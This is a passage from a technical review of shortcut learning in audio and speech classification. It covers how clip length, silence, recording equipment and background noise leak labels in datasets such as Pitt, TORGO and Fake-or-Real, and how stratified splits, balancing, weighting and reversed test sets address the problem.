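| Emotion in the voice | 0.4% to 14.6% | 1.3% to 25.9% | 0.0% to 3.4% |
| Background sound | 0.7% to 14.3% | 2.4% to 29.8% | 0.0% to 7.9% |
| Speaker's age or gender | 0.9% to 72.8% | 0.0% to 52.2% | 3.4% to 34.1% |

The words misled the models that scored below 15%, since random guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time. When words and voice conflicted, 64.7% of GPT-4o-Audio's answers about emotion matched the words and 1.0% matched the voice. When the prompt was also misleading, 99.7% matched the text. Most models were better at judging the speaker's age and gender, perhaps because these are easier to hear. The clips used synthetic speech, and natural voices might convey emotion more clearly, although human listeners could identify the cues.

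Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models detect the sound but rely more on the text. Their evidence is a sensitivity score, which was often above 60%, but a model that ignored the voice completely would also score highly. The score measures how often the grade changes between a clip whose words and sound agree and one where they conflict. A model that used only the words would label a happy sentence happy in both clips, which is correct when the voice is happy and wrong when the voice is sad, so the grade would change even though the answer stayed the same. Comparing the answers themselves would be a better test, because a model whose answer changes when the same sentence is spoken in a different voice has responded to the sound.

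## Recording conditions and background sound as cues

Even when all clips have the same length, those with different labels can differ in background noise, room, microphone or file format. In Du and colleagues' benchmark, one of the human music sources stood out because of its MP3 encoding, even in five-second excerpts. Clinical speech datasets are especially prone to such differences because researchers often record patients and healthy volunteers in different rooms or with different equipment.

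### Silence in the Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. People with and without the disease describe the same picture to an interviewer. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trained wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model, on the first 35 seconds of each recording. The model's accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 78% to 81% on three other datasets. The gap was suspicious because two of those datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo, consist of Pitt recordings that the organisers of two research challenges had denoised.

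The researchers then used the corpus's transcripts, which mark when each person speaks, to extract the stretches in which nobody spoke. They joined these into one clip per recording and kept the first 35 seconds. A model trained and tested on these clips was right 98.9% of the time.

| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
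| Pitt, noise removed | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin dataset | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | not reported | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | not reported | 61.3% |

Silence alone gave nearly 100% on the original Pitt recordings, but only 57% to 63% on the other datasets and on the cleaned Pitt recordings. The paper's abstract compares the Pitt silence result with about 80% elsewhere, but that 80% is for whole recordings.

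The model relied on the sound of the silence rather than its length. Length was a possible cue because pauses can be a symptom of Alzheimer's disease, so the silence might have contained real evidence. Joining the pauses hides how long each one was, but not necessarily their total. The experiment used 260 silence clips and only 255 whole recordings of more than 35 seconds, so some of the silence clips were probably shorter than 35 seconds, and the model could have used their length. But removing noise, which does not change a clip's length, cut the accuracy to 63.1%. A program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would have done as well, since about 63% of the participants had the disease.

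Three other checks also point to the room or the recorder:

- A model trained only on the participants' speech identified the participant's diagnosis from the *interviewer's* speech 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin dataset. The interviewer does not have the disease but shares the participant's room and recorder.
- Simpler classifiers using standard acoustic measurements were right on up to 87.6% of the Pitt silence clips but only 55.5% of the Mandarin ones, so the result was not a quirk of wav2vec 2.0.
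- Removing noise from the Mandarin recordings barely changed the results, so the cleaning does not seem to destroy the evidence of disease in speech.

Liu and colleagues list earlier accuracies of up to 94.2% on the original Pitt recordings, but those figures are now weak evidence of how well anyone can detect the disease from speech.

### Traces of the equipment

*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) looks for the causes in the files themselves. Classifiers given only the non-speech parts of ADReSSo reached a mean AUC of 0.66, and noise removal did not consistently lower it. One possible cause is the MP3 encoding, since 16 of the 77 control recordings use a bit-rate mode that no other recording uses. (The paper calls this mode constant in one place and variable in another.)

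The encoding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A program that recognised those 16 recordings perfectly and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of about 0.60. The researchers could identify the bit-rate mode from frequencies between 14 and 16 kHz, but their classifiers received audio at 16,000 samples per second, which carries nothing above 8 kHz. To detect the mode, the classifiers would have needed fainter traces at lower frequencies.

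In a second dataset, from Chile, the equipment differs more clearly between patients and controls. The sampling rate is 11,025 Hz for 16 of the 21 patients' recordings but only two of the 18 controls' recordings. A program that used only the sampling rate would classify 32 of the 39 files (82%) correctly. After the researchers converted every file to the lowest rate, the non-speech parts still gave a mean AUC of up to 0.75. This is probably because the sampling rate is linked to a particular recorder, which also affects the audio in ways that the conversion doesn't remove.

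Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2026), in *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets*, have turned this test into public software. It tries to predict the label from the non-speech regions alone, and a result better than chance is a warning. A result near chance is weaker evidence, because some recording conditions, such as reverberation, are audible only when someone speaks. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found that a measure of reverberation differed significantly between patients and controls in the ADReSSo training set. They could predict this measure from a speech model's early layers when the audio included speech, but hardly at all when it contained only the non-speech parts.

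A recording condition can also affect a model's answers when it is similar in both groups. In Kopar and colleagues' study, the noise level did not differ significantly between patients and controls, yet adding noise changed up to 51% of the classifiers' diagnoses. That maximum comes from the first layer of the speech model, whereas detection worked best at layer 12. The classifiers had also never trained on recordings with this added noise, so some of the changes may be ordinary degradation. Still, matching the noise levels of two groups does not show that a model's answers will stay the same in a noisier clinic.

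### An audit of five clinical datasets

Jouaiti and Ma extended the silence test to five widely used datasets in *All I Hear is Noise?* (September 2026). They trained the same type of classifier on whole recordings, on the first second of each recording, and on the joined non-speech segments, with and without noise removal. They repeated this with three sets of features: 6,373 acoustic measurements (ComParE), 88 acoustic measurements (eGeMAPS), and the output of wav2vec 2.0. In each dataset, they used about 80% of the speakers for training and the rest for testing.

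The table gives their results without noise removal. The score is the weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages across classes, with larger classes counting more. A perfect score is 1. Each cell gives the score for whole recordings, then for silence.

| Dataset | Label | ComParE | eGeMAPS | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
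| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.89 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.46 |

TORGO clearly failed, because classifiers did better on silence than on the whole recording with every set of features. The audit's evidence is thin, since TORGO has 15 speakers and a fifth of them is three people. But Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, had already tested seven classifiers on TORGO, holding out each speaker in turn. Six did better on non-speech than on speech, and one of them scored 71.1% on speech and 100% on non-speech. The dysarthric speakers' recordings were also noisier on average.

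UCLASS failed in a different sense. It contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted whether a recording came from a clinic or a university instead of a diagnosis. Their success shows that the recording site can be detected from the audio. A model could use the site as a shortcut for diagnosis only if patients and controls were recorded at different sites.

MDVR-KCL did best. Silence alone scored roughly at chance, far below the whole recordings, except after noise removal, when it scored 0.87 with the ComParE features but only 0.60 and 0.54 with the others. One odd result is not surprising with about seven test speakers.

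The other two datasets are harder to judge. In NeuroVoz, silence did almost as well as the whole recording with two of the three feature sets, even though, according to the dataset's protocol, everyone was recorded in the same room conditions with the same equipment. The "silence" may have included some speech, because the speech detector used a strict threshold and could have missed weak or slurred sounds. In DAIC-WOZ, always predicting "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Neither silence nor whole recordings did much better, so comparing them reveals little about shortcuts. The paper's summary, that silence frequently matched or exceeded full audio "across all datasets", is therefore too broad.

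Jouaiti and Ma also looked for the cue in TORGO. The classifier relied most on measures of loudness, which depend on the microphone's position and settings. When they gave all the recordings the same average loudness, the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence, so other cues remained.

### Planted background noise

Nobody knows all the cues in real recordings, so it is hard to tell whether a remedy has removed them. Deliberately adding a cue, as Shim and colleagues did with MP3 compression, avoids this problem.

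In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) used IEMOCAP, a standard collection of emotional speech, and gave each of four emotions a different background noise (kitchen, park, meeting or cafeteria). The noise does not change the length of a clip.

| Training audio | Tested with the same noises | Tested on clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | not applicable | 59.3% |
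| Noise at 1/100 of the speech's power | 82.5% | 44.2% |
| Noise at 1/10 of the speech's power | 94.4% | 28.2% |

The figures are balanced accuracies, and chance is 25%. With the louder noise, the model scored very well on matching recordings but had learned almost nothing about emotion that it could apply to clean speech.

Noise removal did not solve the problem. When the researchers ran the training and test audio through the same speech enhancement program, accuracy was between 75% and 85%. The speech alone supports only about 59%, so the enhanced audio must have kept traces of the noise or gained new artifacts that differed by emotion. A drop in accuracy after noise removal therefore does not prove that a dataset is clean. The stronger evidence in the Pitt study is that a model retrained on the cleaned silence did no better than the majority baseline.

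### Locating a cue in time

The silence test can show that a cue exists but cannot identify it, and it does not apply to music or everyday sounds. Time-localised explanations are more general. They use only a model's inputs and outputs to estimate which moments of a clip its decision depends on.

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, compared several versions of the method. The most accurate works as follows:

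1. Divide the clip into segments of 100 milliseconds.
2. Make about 3,000 altered copies, each with a different 20% to 40% of the segments replaced by zeros or noise.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score for the class it originally chose.
4. Train a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict that score from the list of replaced segments.
5. Read off how much each segment contributes to the random forest's predictions. Segments that matter a lot are the explanation.

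The researchers tested whether explanations of a model's predictions could expose a shortcut by adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" utterance in IEMOCAP. The model's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, and the explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In one example, the model trained on the original recordings depended most on the word "great", while the model trained with coughs depended on the cough.

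Someone still has to recognise the problem in an explanation of a single clip. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers with planted cues and asked 200 people to judge whether a model was reliable. None of the three types of explanation tested helped participants who had not been told what cue to look for. In separate measurements, the methods were also worse at detecting a blurred background than a visible tag, even when the cue was known. The study used images, but a faint hum in a recording is at least as easy to overlook as a blurred background.

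### From single moments to recurring sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, reduce the dependence on a prior suspicion by collecting explanations from many clips and naming what they have in common:

1. Compute a time-localised explanation for each of 30 clips per class.
2. Keep the most important 10% of each clip and replace the rest with zeros.
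3. Have six audio language models describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, have a text model reduce the 30 descriptions to five sounds that recur in the class and are absent from the others.
5. Keep a sound only if it appears for at least three of the six models, since a single model may imagine sounds.

A person then reads the short list and decides which sounds have no business being there.

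The researchers tested this on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds. They paired each of five classes with a background sound. For example, every applause clip in one version of the data also contained laughter, and none did in the other. They considered a shortcut learned if a model trained with the background did significantly worse on clips without it. The table shows balanced accuracy for each class against all others.

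| Class and planted background | Tested with background | Tested without | Sounds named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

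By this criterion, four models had learned the shortcut, and the method clearly identified it for three of them. For the fourth, the bird model, it produced only "continuous sound", so an investigator would have to listen to identify the sound. The method did not report a clock for the dog model, which had not learned to use it.

The evidence that the bird model used the wind is also weaker than it looks in the table. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and those with wind may be easier. A model trained without wind scored 0.845 on the windy clips and 0.762 on the others, a gap of 0.083, which is nearly half the gap for the model trained with wind. For cars and liquids, the corresponding gaps were close to zero.

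Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the method never named a background sound that the model had not learned to use. But its lists still include distracting entries, such as "beep" and "explosion" alongside applause and crowd noise for applause without laughter. The researchers trace "beep" to music that the method had cut into fragments, and "explosion" to a misidentified burst of clapping. Someone auditing an unfamiliar dataset would have to work out the source of such entries without knowing which cues to expect.

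### Cues that have no moment

Time-localised explanations identify moments that matter more than others, so they are poorly suited to a cue that runs through the whole clip, such as the noises in Amiri and colleagues' experiment. Replacing 20% to 40% of such a clip leaves most of the noise in place, so the model's score may hardly change. A trace of MP3 compression can be even harder to identify, since an audio language model may have no name for it.

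Total duration is an even harder case. The method replaces segments without removing them, so all 3,000 copies are as long as the original. A detector that used only duration would give every copy the same score, leaving the random forest nothing to learn. The later steps would still keep the top 10% of segments, however little those segments matter, so they would not reveal the failure. The language models would then describe an arbitrary part of the recording, and the list might contain reasonable sounds.

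A detector that infers length from zero padding could cause a different error. Zeros in the last segments of a clip look like extra padding, so the explanation might mark the end of the clip as important. The investigator would then get a description of whatever sound was there.

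## Splitting and balancing by length and label

Clip length is easier to measure than a faint hum or a trace of compression, so a dataset designer can control it directly. A stratified split gives the training, validation and test sets the same mix of lengths and labels. Balancing selects, adds or weights clips so that every length bin has the same mix of labels. Balancing weakens a length cue, but a stratified split preserves it in the test set, which is why ALR's proportional bins could not prevent duration-based bias.

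### Making a stratified split

The 1,000-clip example used earlier to measure the strength of a length cue has 90 positive and 210 negative clips in the short bin, 200 of each in the medium bin, and 210 positive and 90 negative in the long bin. To split such a dataset, the designer can proceed as follows:

1. Combine each clip's label and duration bin into one cell, such as "short, positive". The example has six cells.
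2. Group the clips that share a speaker or a source recording. Each group must stay in one set.
3. Set a target for every cell. A test set with 20% of the data needs 18 of the 90 short positive clips, 42 of the 210 short negative ones, and so on.
4. Assign whole groups to the sets, keeping the counts as close to the targets as possible.
5. Recount the cells in each set and compare the label shares in each bin.

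Grouping related clips in one set prevents a model from scoring well by recognising a familiar source. *FSD50K* (2020) describes a collection of 51,197 clips of everyday sounds from the website Freesound. Its designers kept each uploader's clips in one set because clips from one person often share a sound source, place or recorder.

Assigning the groups is the hard part, since one speaker may bring clips from several cells. Reichel, in *splitutils*, a Python tool for dividing speech data, solves this by trial and error. By default, the program tries 30 splits that keep speakers separate and chooses the one with the lowest score:

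score = (Σ *w*(*v*) × JS(*v*) + *w*(*d*) × *d*) / (Σ *w*(*v*) + *w*(*d*))

Here *v* runs over the variables to stratify, and JS(*v*) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a variable's distribution in the test set and in the whole dataset. The term *d* is the difference between the test set's share of the clips and its share of the speakers. The designer chooses the weights *w* according to what matters most.

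A designer who enters label and duration bin as two separate variables will miss the link between them. These two test sets of 200 clips would get the same score:

| Test set | Short, positive / negative | Medium, positive / negative | Long, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 18 / 42 | 40 / 40 | 42 / 18 |
| Reversed | 42 / 18 | 40 / 40 | 18 / 42 |

Both splits have 100 positive clips, and each has 60 short, 80 medium and 60 long clips. But short clips are mostly negative in one split and mostly positive in the other. Stratifying by the combination of length and label, as a single variable, avoids this problem.

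With few speakers, even the best split may be uneven. In an example in Reichel's documentation, with 100 items from eight groups, one category makes up 44% of the data but 54% of the test set. Narrow duration bins make this worse. According to the documentation of nirs4all, a library for analysing near-infrared spectra, a grouped split may fail to stratify if there are too many bins for the number of groups.

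Other goals can conflict with matching lengths. FSD50K filled its evaluation set first with clips from people who had uploaded only a few per class, to make the set more varied. Those people tend to upload longer recordings, and the average clip lasts 9.8 seconds in the evaluation set but 7.1 seconds in the development set. This difference does not create a shortcut by itself.

### Clips with several labels

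A street recording may have the labels "car", "speech" and "dog". Splitting each combination of labels separately soon becomes impractical. Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas (2011), in *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data*, counted 7,366 different combinations in a collection of 8,000 images. Most occurred only once, so no method could divide them between sets.

Their alternative, iterative stratification, handles one label at a time:

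1. Calculate how many clips each set should receive in total and for each label.
2. Choose the label with the fewest unassigned clips.
3. Give each of its clips to the set that still needs the most clips with that label. If sets tie, choose the one that needs the most clips overall, and break any remaining tie at random.
4. After each assignment, reduce that set's remaining need for every label the clip has.
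5. Return to step 2 until every clip has a set.

The algorithm handles rare labels first because mistakes with them are hard to fix, while common labels have enough clips to correct an imbalance later. Suppose only five clips contain a siren, and 80% of the data should go to training. The algorithm puts four of these clips in the training set and one in the test set. A random split would leave the test set without a siren about a third of the time.

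Sechidis and colleagues compared iterative stratification with random splits and with splits by label combination on 13 datasets. Iterative stratification preserved the label proportions best on ten of them, but its sets matched the intended sizes less closely. On the image collection, it was the only method that gave every test set at least one example of every label.

A designer can include duration by treating each duration bin as another label. This preserves the shares of short clips and dog clips, but not of *short dog* clips. The designer can address this by adding combined labels such as "dog, short", or by using the version of the algorithm in *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (Szymański and Kajdanowicz, 2017), which also takes pairs of labels into account. The basic algorithm assigns clips individually, so it would put clips by the same speaker in different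 sets. FSD50K's designers considered it unsuitable for their constraints and wrote their own procedure, which assigns clips uploader by uploader.

### Why a length rule survives stratification

In the example, an 80/20 stratified split leaves 72 positive and 168 negative short clips for training, and the reverse for long clips. A model can learn from them that short clips are negative and long ones positive. In the medium bin it can give either answer. On the stratified test set, this rule is right on 42 short clips, 40 medium ones and 42 long ones:

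(42 + 40 + 42) / 200 = 62%

That is exactly its accuracy on the full dataset. A random split would give about the same result, with some chance variation, so stratification only makes the shortcut more reliable.

Sahidullah and colleagues call data "covariate-matched" if positive training clips have the same distribution as positive test clips, and negative training clips the same distribution as negative test clips. Stratifying by label and duration achieves this for length. However, this matching compares training clips with test clips that have the same label, while a length cue is a difference between positive and negative clips, so a perfectly matched dataset can still have a strong length cue.

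Stratification is still useful because it makes scores less dependent on the luck of the split. Sechidis and colleagues found that random splits generally gave the most variable results.

### Balancing the bins

To balance the example by selection, the designer keeps all 90 positive clips in the short bin and draws 90 of the 210 negative ones at random. The long bin gets the same treatment with the labels exchanged, and the medium bin is already balanced. This leaves

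180 + 400 + 180 = 760 clips

Half the clips in every bin are now positive, so a rule that gives the same answer for every clip in a bin will be 50% accurate.

If the test set is balanced, a model can't raise its score by predicting labels from clip length. But a model trained on unbalanced data may still use length and make mistakes because of it. Balancing the training set means that using length no longer helps the model during training.

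Selection discards 240 clips. *When More is Less* (2023) examined this trade-off between balance and dataset size in medical data from several hospitals, where the hospital can become a shortcut if a disease is more common in one of them. Balancing the disease rates between two hospitals often, but not always, improved the results for the worst-served group of patients. The benefit was more consistent when the researchers compared training sets of equal size, so lost data partly explains the failures.

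Adding clips avoids the loss. The example needs 120 more short positive clips and 120 more long negative ones, for a total of 1,240. These are easy to produce if they are generated music and the generator's output length is adjustable, but expensive to collect if they are recordings of patients.

Sometimes the designer can add the cue to the class that lacks it. *The Watermark Shortcut* describes speech deepfake detectors that learned to treat a watermark as a sign of synthetic speech, because only the synthetic training clips had one. Retraining with watermarks on both human and synthetic speech removed the shortcut without discarding any clips.

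### Weighting instead of discarding

The designer can also keep all 1,000 clips and count some more than others. For a clip with label *y* in bin *b*, the weight is

*w*(*y*, *b*) = (*N*_y × *N*_b) / (*N* × *N*_yb)

where *N*_y is the number of clips with that label, *N*_b the number in that bin, *N*_yb the number with both, and *N* the total. A short positive clip gets a weight of (500 × 300) / (1,000 × 90) = 1.67, and a short negative one 0.71. The 90 positive clips then count as 150, as do the 210 negative ones, and the weighted accuracy of the length rule is 50%. In training, the weight multiplies the penalty for an error on the clip.

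Unequal weights make results less precise, because a few clips have a large influence. A standard approximation expresses this as an effective number of clips:

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

In the example, *n*_eff is 1,000² / 1,114, or about 897. Standard errors are about 6% larger than with 1,000 equally weighted clips, whereas using only the 760 clips that remain after selection makes them 15% larger.

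Weighting greatly reduces the effective number of clips when the cue is strong. Suppose only 6 of the 300 short clips were positive and only 6 of the 300 long ones were negative. Each of these 12 clips would have a weight of 25, and the effective number would fall to about 124. One mislabeled clip among the 12 could noticeably change the score.

If a cell is empty, the formula divides by zero. This happens in the aircraft dataset described earlier, where the original recordings with and without aircraft have no durations in common, so neither weighting nor selection can balance them.

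*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses a form of reweighting called permutation weighting, which needs no bins. To apply it to length, a designer would copy the dataset and shuffle the labels in the copy, so that length and label are unrelated there. The designer would then train a classifier to distinguish the original pairs of length and label from the shuffled ones. Clips whose pairs look more typical of the shuffled copy would get larger weights.

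A designer can also change the training instead of the data. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) add a training penalty that discourages a model from using a known shortcut. The method needs the shortcut's value for each training example, which is easy to provide for clip length.

### Reversed test sets

The reversed test set in the earlier table tests more directly whether a model relies on length. The rule learned in training is right on only 18 short clips, 40 medium ones and 18 long ones:

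(18 + 40 + 18) / 200 = 38%

A model that ignores length should score about the same on stratified, balanced and reversed test sets, provided the clips are otherwise equally difficult.

Taking a reversed test set from the same 1,000 clips strengthens the length cue in the clips left for training. The test set takes 42 of the 90 short positive clips but only 18 of the 210 short negative ones, so the positive share of the remaining short clips falls from 30% to 20%. The length rule then correctly labels 68% of the training data instead of 62%. A fair comparison therefore evaluates the same trained model on all the test sets.

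In the compression experiment by Shim and colleagues, an extreme case of the same test, reversing a planted cue drove the error rate to almost 100%. *Beyond Silence* (2024) extends that work by altering only the training or only the test data, and only one class at a time, which shows how the cue affects each class.

Reversed test sets are less suitable for ranking models, because a developer who knows about the reversal can exploit it:

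| Test set | Rule learned in training | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 62% | 38% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | 38% | 62% |

Something similar happened in research on answering questions about images. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, a dataset made by rearranging an earlier one so that the typical answers to each kind of question differed between training and testing. Almost all published methods evaluated on it were designed specifically to score well on its test set. A balanced test set is safer for rankings, since neither following a surface cue nor reversing it does better than chance.

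### The DMER emotion study

A study of emotion recognition shows how a careful split can leave a length cue untouched. Gkikas, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *MUPA²E*, trained a model to judge from facial video and EEG whether a person was watching a film clip meant to evoke positive or negative emotion. Their data came from 73 participants in the DMER dataset, who all watched the same eight positive and eight negative film clips. (The researchers left out another 16 clips meant to evoke mixed emotions.)

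The researchers put 48 participants in the training set, 12 in the validation set and 13 in the test set, stratified by how difficult each participant was to classify. But the recordings varied in length, and the researchers padded the shorter ones with zeros. After their main experiments, they found that 62.16% of the positive trials lasted 30 seconds, compared with 25.04% of the negative ones.

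A rule that labels every 30-second trial positive and every other trial negative is right on 62.16% of the positive trials and 74.96% of the negative ones, for an average of 68.56%. The model's test accuracy was 70.07%.

The percentages are close to five eighths and two eighths, so probably five of the positive film clips and two of the negative ones lasted 30 seconds, and every participant's recordings had the same lengths as the clips. Each set therefore had almost the same link between length and label, no matter how the researchers divided the participants. The cross-subject split in the brain-decoding study had the same flaw.

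The validation results look even more suspicious. If all 12 participants completed all 16 trials, the duration rule would be right on 132 of 192 trials, or 68.75%. The researchers tested 13 configurations using video, EEG or both, with accuracies from 68.75% to 70.31%. Four matched the rule's accuracy exactly, and none beat it by more than three trials. Signals this different would be unlikely to give such similar results unless the models relied on something the signals share, and padding is an obvious candidate. Comparing the models' predictions with the rule's, trial by trial, would show whether the models were following it.

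When the researchers cropped every recording to its first 20 seconds and retrained the model, its test accuracy fell to 62.71%. The drop is consistent with the model having used length, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The test set has at most 208 trials, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and cropping also removed a third of the signal from the 30-second trials. When they instead tested the cropped configuration on each participant in turn, training on the others, accuracy averaged 76.37%. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the second suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of participants.

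Cropping leaves another possible shortcut. The test participants watched the same film clips as the training participants, so a model might recognise a clip from typical reactions to its scenes without learning anything general about emotion. To rule this out, the researchers would have to split the data by film clip as well as by participant, which is difficult with only 16 clips.

### The debate on balancing

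Researchers who work with text disagree about how far balancing should go. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single feature in a language understanding task should be informative about the label, so for every feature *x*_i, the probability *p*(*y* | *x*_i) should be the same for all labels *y*. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because its meaning depends on the context.

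They also explain why collecting more data does not help. Suppose that people creating a dataset draw examples from an unbiased source with two labels, but discard a proportion *r* of the negative examples that contain a certain word. Among the remaining examples with that word, the positive share is

*p* = 1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 25%, the share is 57%, whatever the size of the dataset. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect and learn. This is consistent with what Rubio and colleagues found when they added ASVspoof 5 training data with a similar silence bias.

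Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single features is not enough. In their four training examples, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the data is balanced, but a model can still memorise the pairs. If it learns that "very good" means positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Length and platform formed this kind of combination in the music benchmark imagined earlier, where the two platforms had opposite length patterns.

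Balancing the combinations as well can leave a model nothing to learn. If the label is 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they are the same, neither digit predicts the label alone, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs would give each pair both labels equally often, so the digits would no longer predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that designers can find a point between too little balancing and too much. They also want models to keep some correlations as default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. But they accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalize.

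Their objections are stronger for words than for clip length. Words carry the meaning that a language model is supposed to use, so balancing them can remove evidence the model needs. In music deepfake detection, a designer can decide in advance that length doesn't count as evidence and balance it without altering the traces of synthesis. The point about combinations does apply to audio. Three duration bins, two platforms, five noise levels and two labels make 60 cells, so a dataset of 1,000 clips would average fewer than 17 per cell.

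Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, suggests deciding which correlations to remove by asking whether changing the feature would change the correct label. Suppose reviewers who mention pizza tend to like it. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not, so the correlation with "pizza" is the one to remove. By this test, the correlation with length should also be removed in synthetic music detection, because shortening a human song does not make it synthetic.

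In clinical recordings, the illness comes before the recording. Eisenstein notes that when the label causes the data, the test becomes whether changing the label would change the feature. Pauses caused by an illness pass this test and are worth keeping, but an interviewer's delay in stopping the recorder fails it, so the designer should measure the two separately before balancing. Eisenstein concludes that telling such features apart requires knowledge of the subject, and a table of counts is not enough to do it.

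Equal label shares do not prove that a feature is irrelevant. If half the positive and half the negative reviews contain a negation, negation alone does not predict the label, yet adding "not" to a review can still reverse its meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that in language tasks, the label often depends on a feature that predicts it. For such a feature, neither equal label shares nor a model that ignores it is the right goal.

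### What balancing by length leaves behind

A wide duration bin can still contain a length cue after balancing, such as the 180.00-second tracks in Echoes. The designer should therefore train a duration-only classifier on the exact durations of the balanced clips and test it on held-out clips. Narrower bins reduce the problem but usually mean discarding more clips.

Balancing by length can also change what the remaining clips contain. If generated tracks are short, balancing favours short human recordings, which may include more jingles, introductions and excerpts than the original collection. A detector could then learn to distinguish jingles from complete generated songs. Checking the genres and sources of the selected clips would reveal this shift in content.

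After clip length is balanced, other properties that vary with length may still differ between labels. Clips of equal length can have different file sizes because of compression, or come from different platforms. Balancing total duration can even create a new cue. If human recordings contain more silence, they will contain less speech than synthetic clips of the same length, and a model could use either difference. For speech data, it is therefore better to balance speech and silence durations separately than to balance only their sum.

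## Fixed-length clips and results by duration

Balancing by length is impossible if a dataset has no short human recordings to match its short generated ones. A designer can then give every model clips of the same length, or keep the natural lengths and report separate scores for short and long clips.

### The two-second version of Fake-or-Real

An early example of fixed-length clips is Fake-or-Real (*FoR*; Reimao and Tzerpos, 2019), a speech dataset that combines about 111,000 real human utterances with 87,000 synthetic ones. The real utterances last 5.05 seconds on average and the synthetic ones 2.35 seconds. One of the dataset's four versions cuts every file off at two seconds.

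Shahriar (2026), in *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning*, writes that the cut serves "to eliminate length-related bias". This is plausible, since the real clips were more than twice as long. *Adaptive re-calibration of channel-wise features for Adversarial Audio Classification* (2022) gives removing bias as the purpose of all four versions. The creators' lab, APTLY, describes the truncation on its *Datasets* page but gives no reason for it. Reimao and Tzerpos (2021) also give no reason when they describe this version in *Synthetic Speech Detection Using Neural Networks*.

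Shahriar counts 69,400 clips in the version with standardised volume and sampling rate, but only 17,870 in the two-second version. The designers may have dropped many synthetic clips because they were too short to fill two seconds, then removed real clips to keep the classes equal.

Truncation to two seconds also affects the classes differently, because it keeps 85% of an average synthetic clip but only 40% of an average real one. Real clips are therefore more likely to stop mid-sentence than synthetic ones. A detector could learn that difference from the pitch of the last word, even though all the files have the same length.

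Clips of equal length can still differ in other cues. Reimao and Tzerpos averaged each two-second clip's frequency features over time and gave the averages to a random forest, which classified 98.54% of the validation clips correctly. Frequencies above 7.2 kHz were the most informative. The researchers suggest that the synthetic speech had little energy there because most synthesisers worked at 16,000 samples per second, while real recordings contained background noise. The best classifier of this type was only 86.94% accurate on a synthesiser absent from the training data, and the best neural network was 92.00% accurate. Adding 200 clips from the new synthesiser to the training data raised the 86.94% to 99.17%, which suggests that the classifiers had learned traces of particular synthesisers.

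Voices are another possible cue. *Open Challenges in Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022) points out that none of the synthetic voices in Fake-or-Real appear in its real speech, so a model could memorise which voices are fake. *Classical Machine Learning Baselines for Deepfake Audio Detection on the Fake-or-Real Dataset* (2026) reports that the splits for the two-second version keep speakers separate, which stops memorised voices from helping on the test set.

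### Cropping

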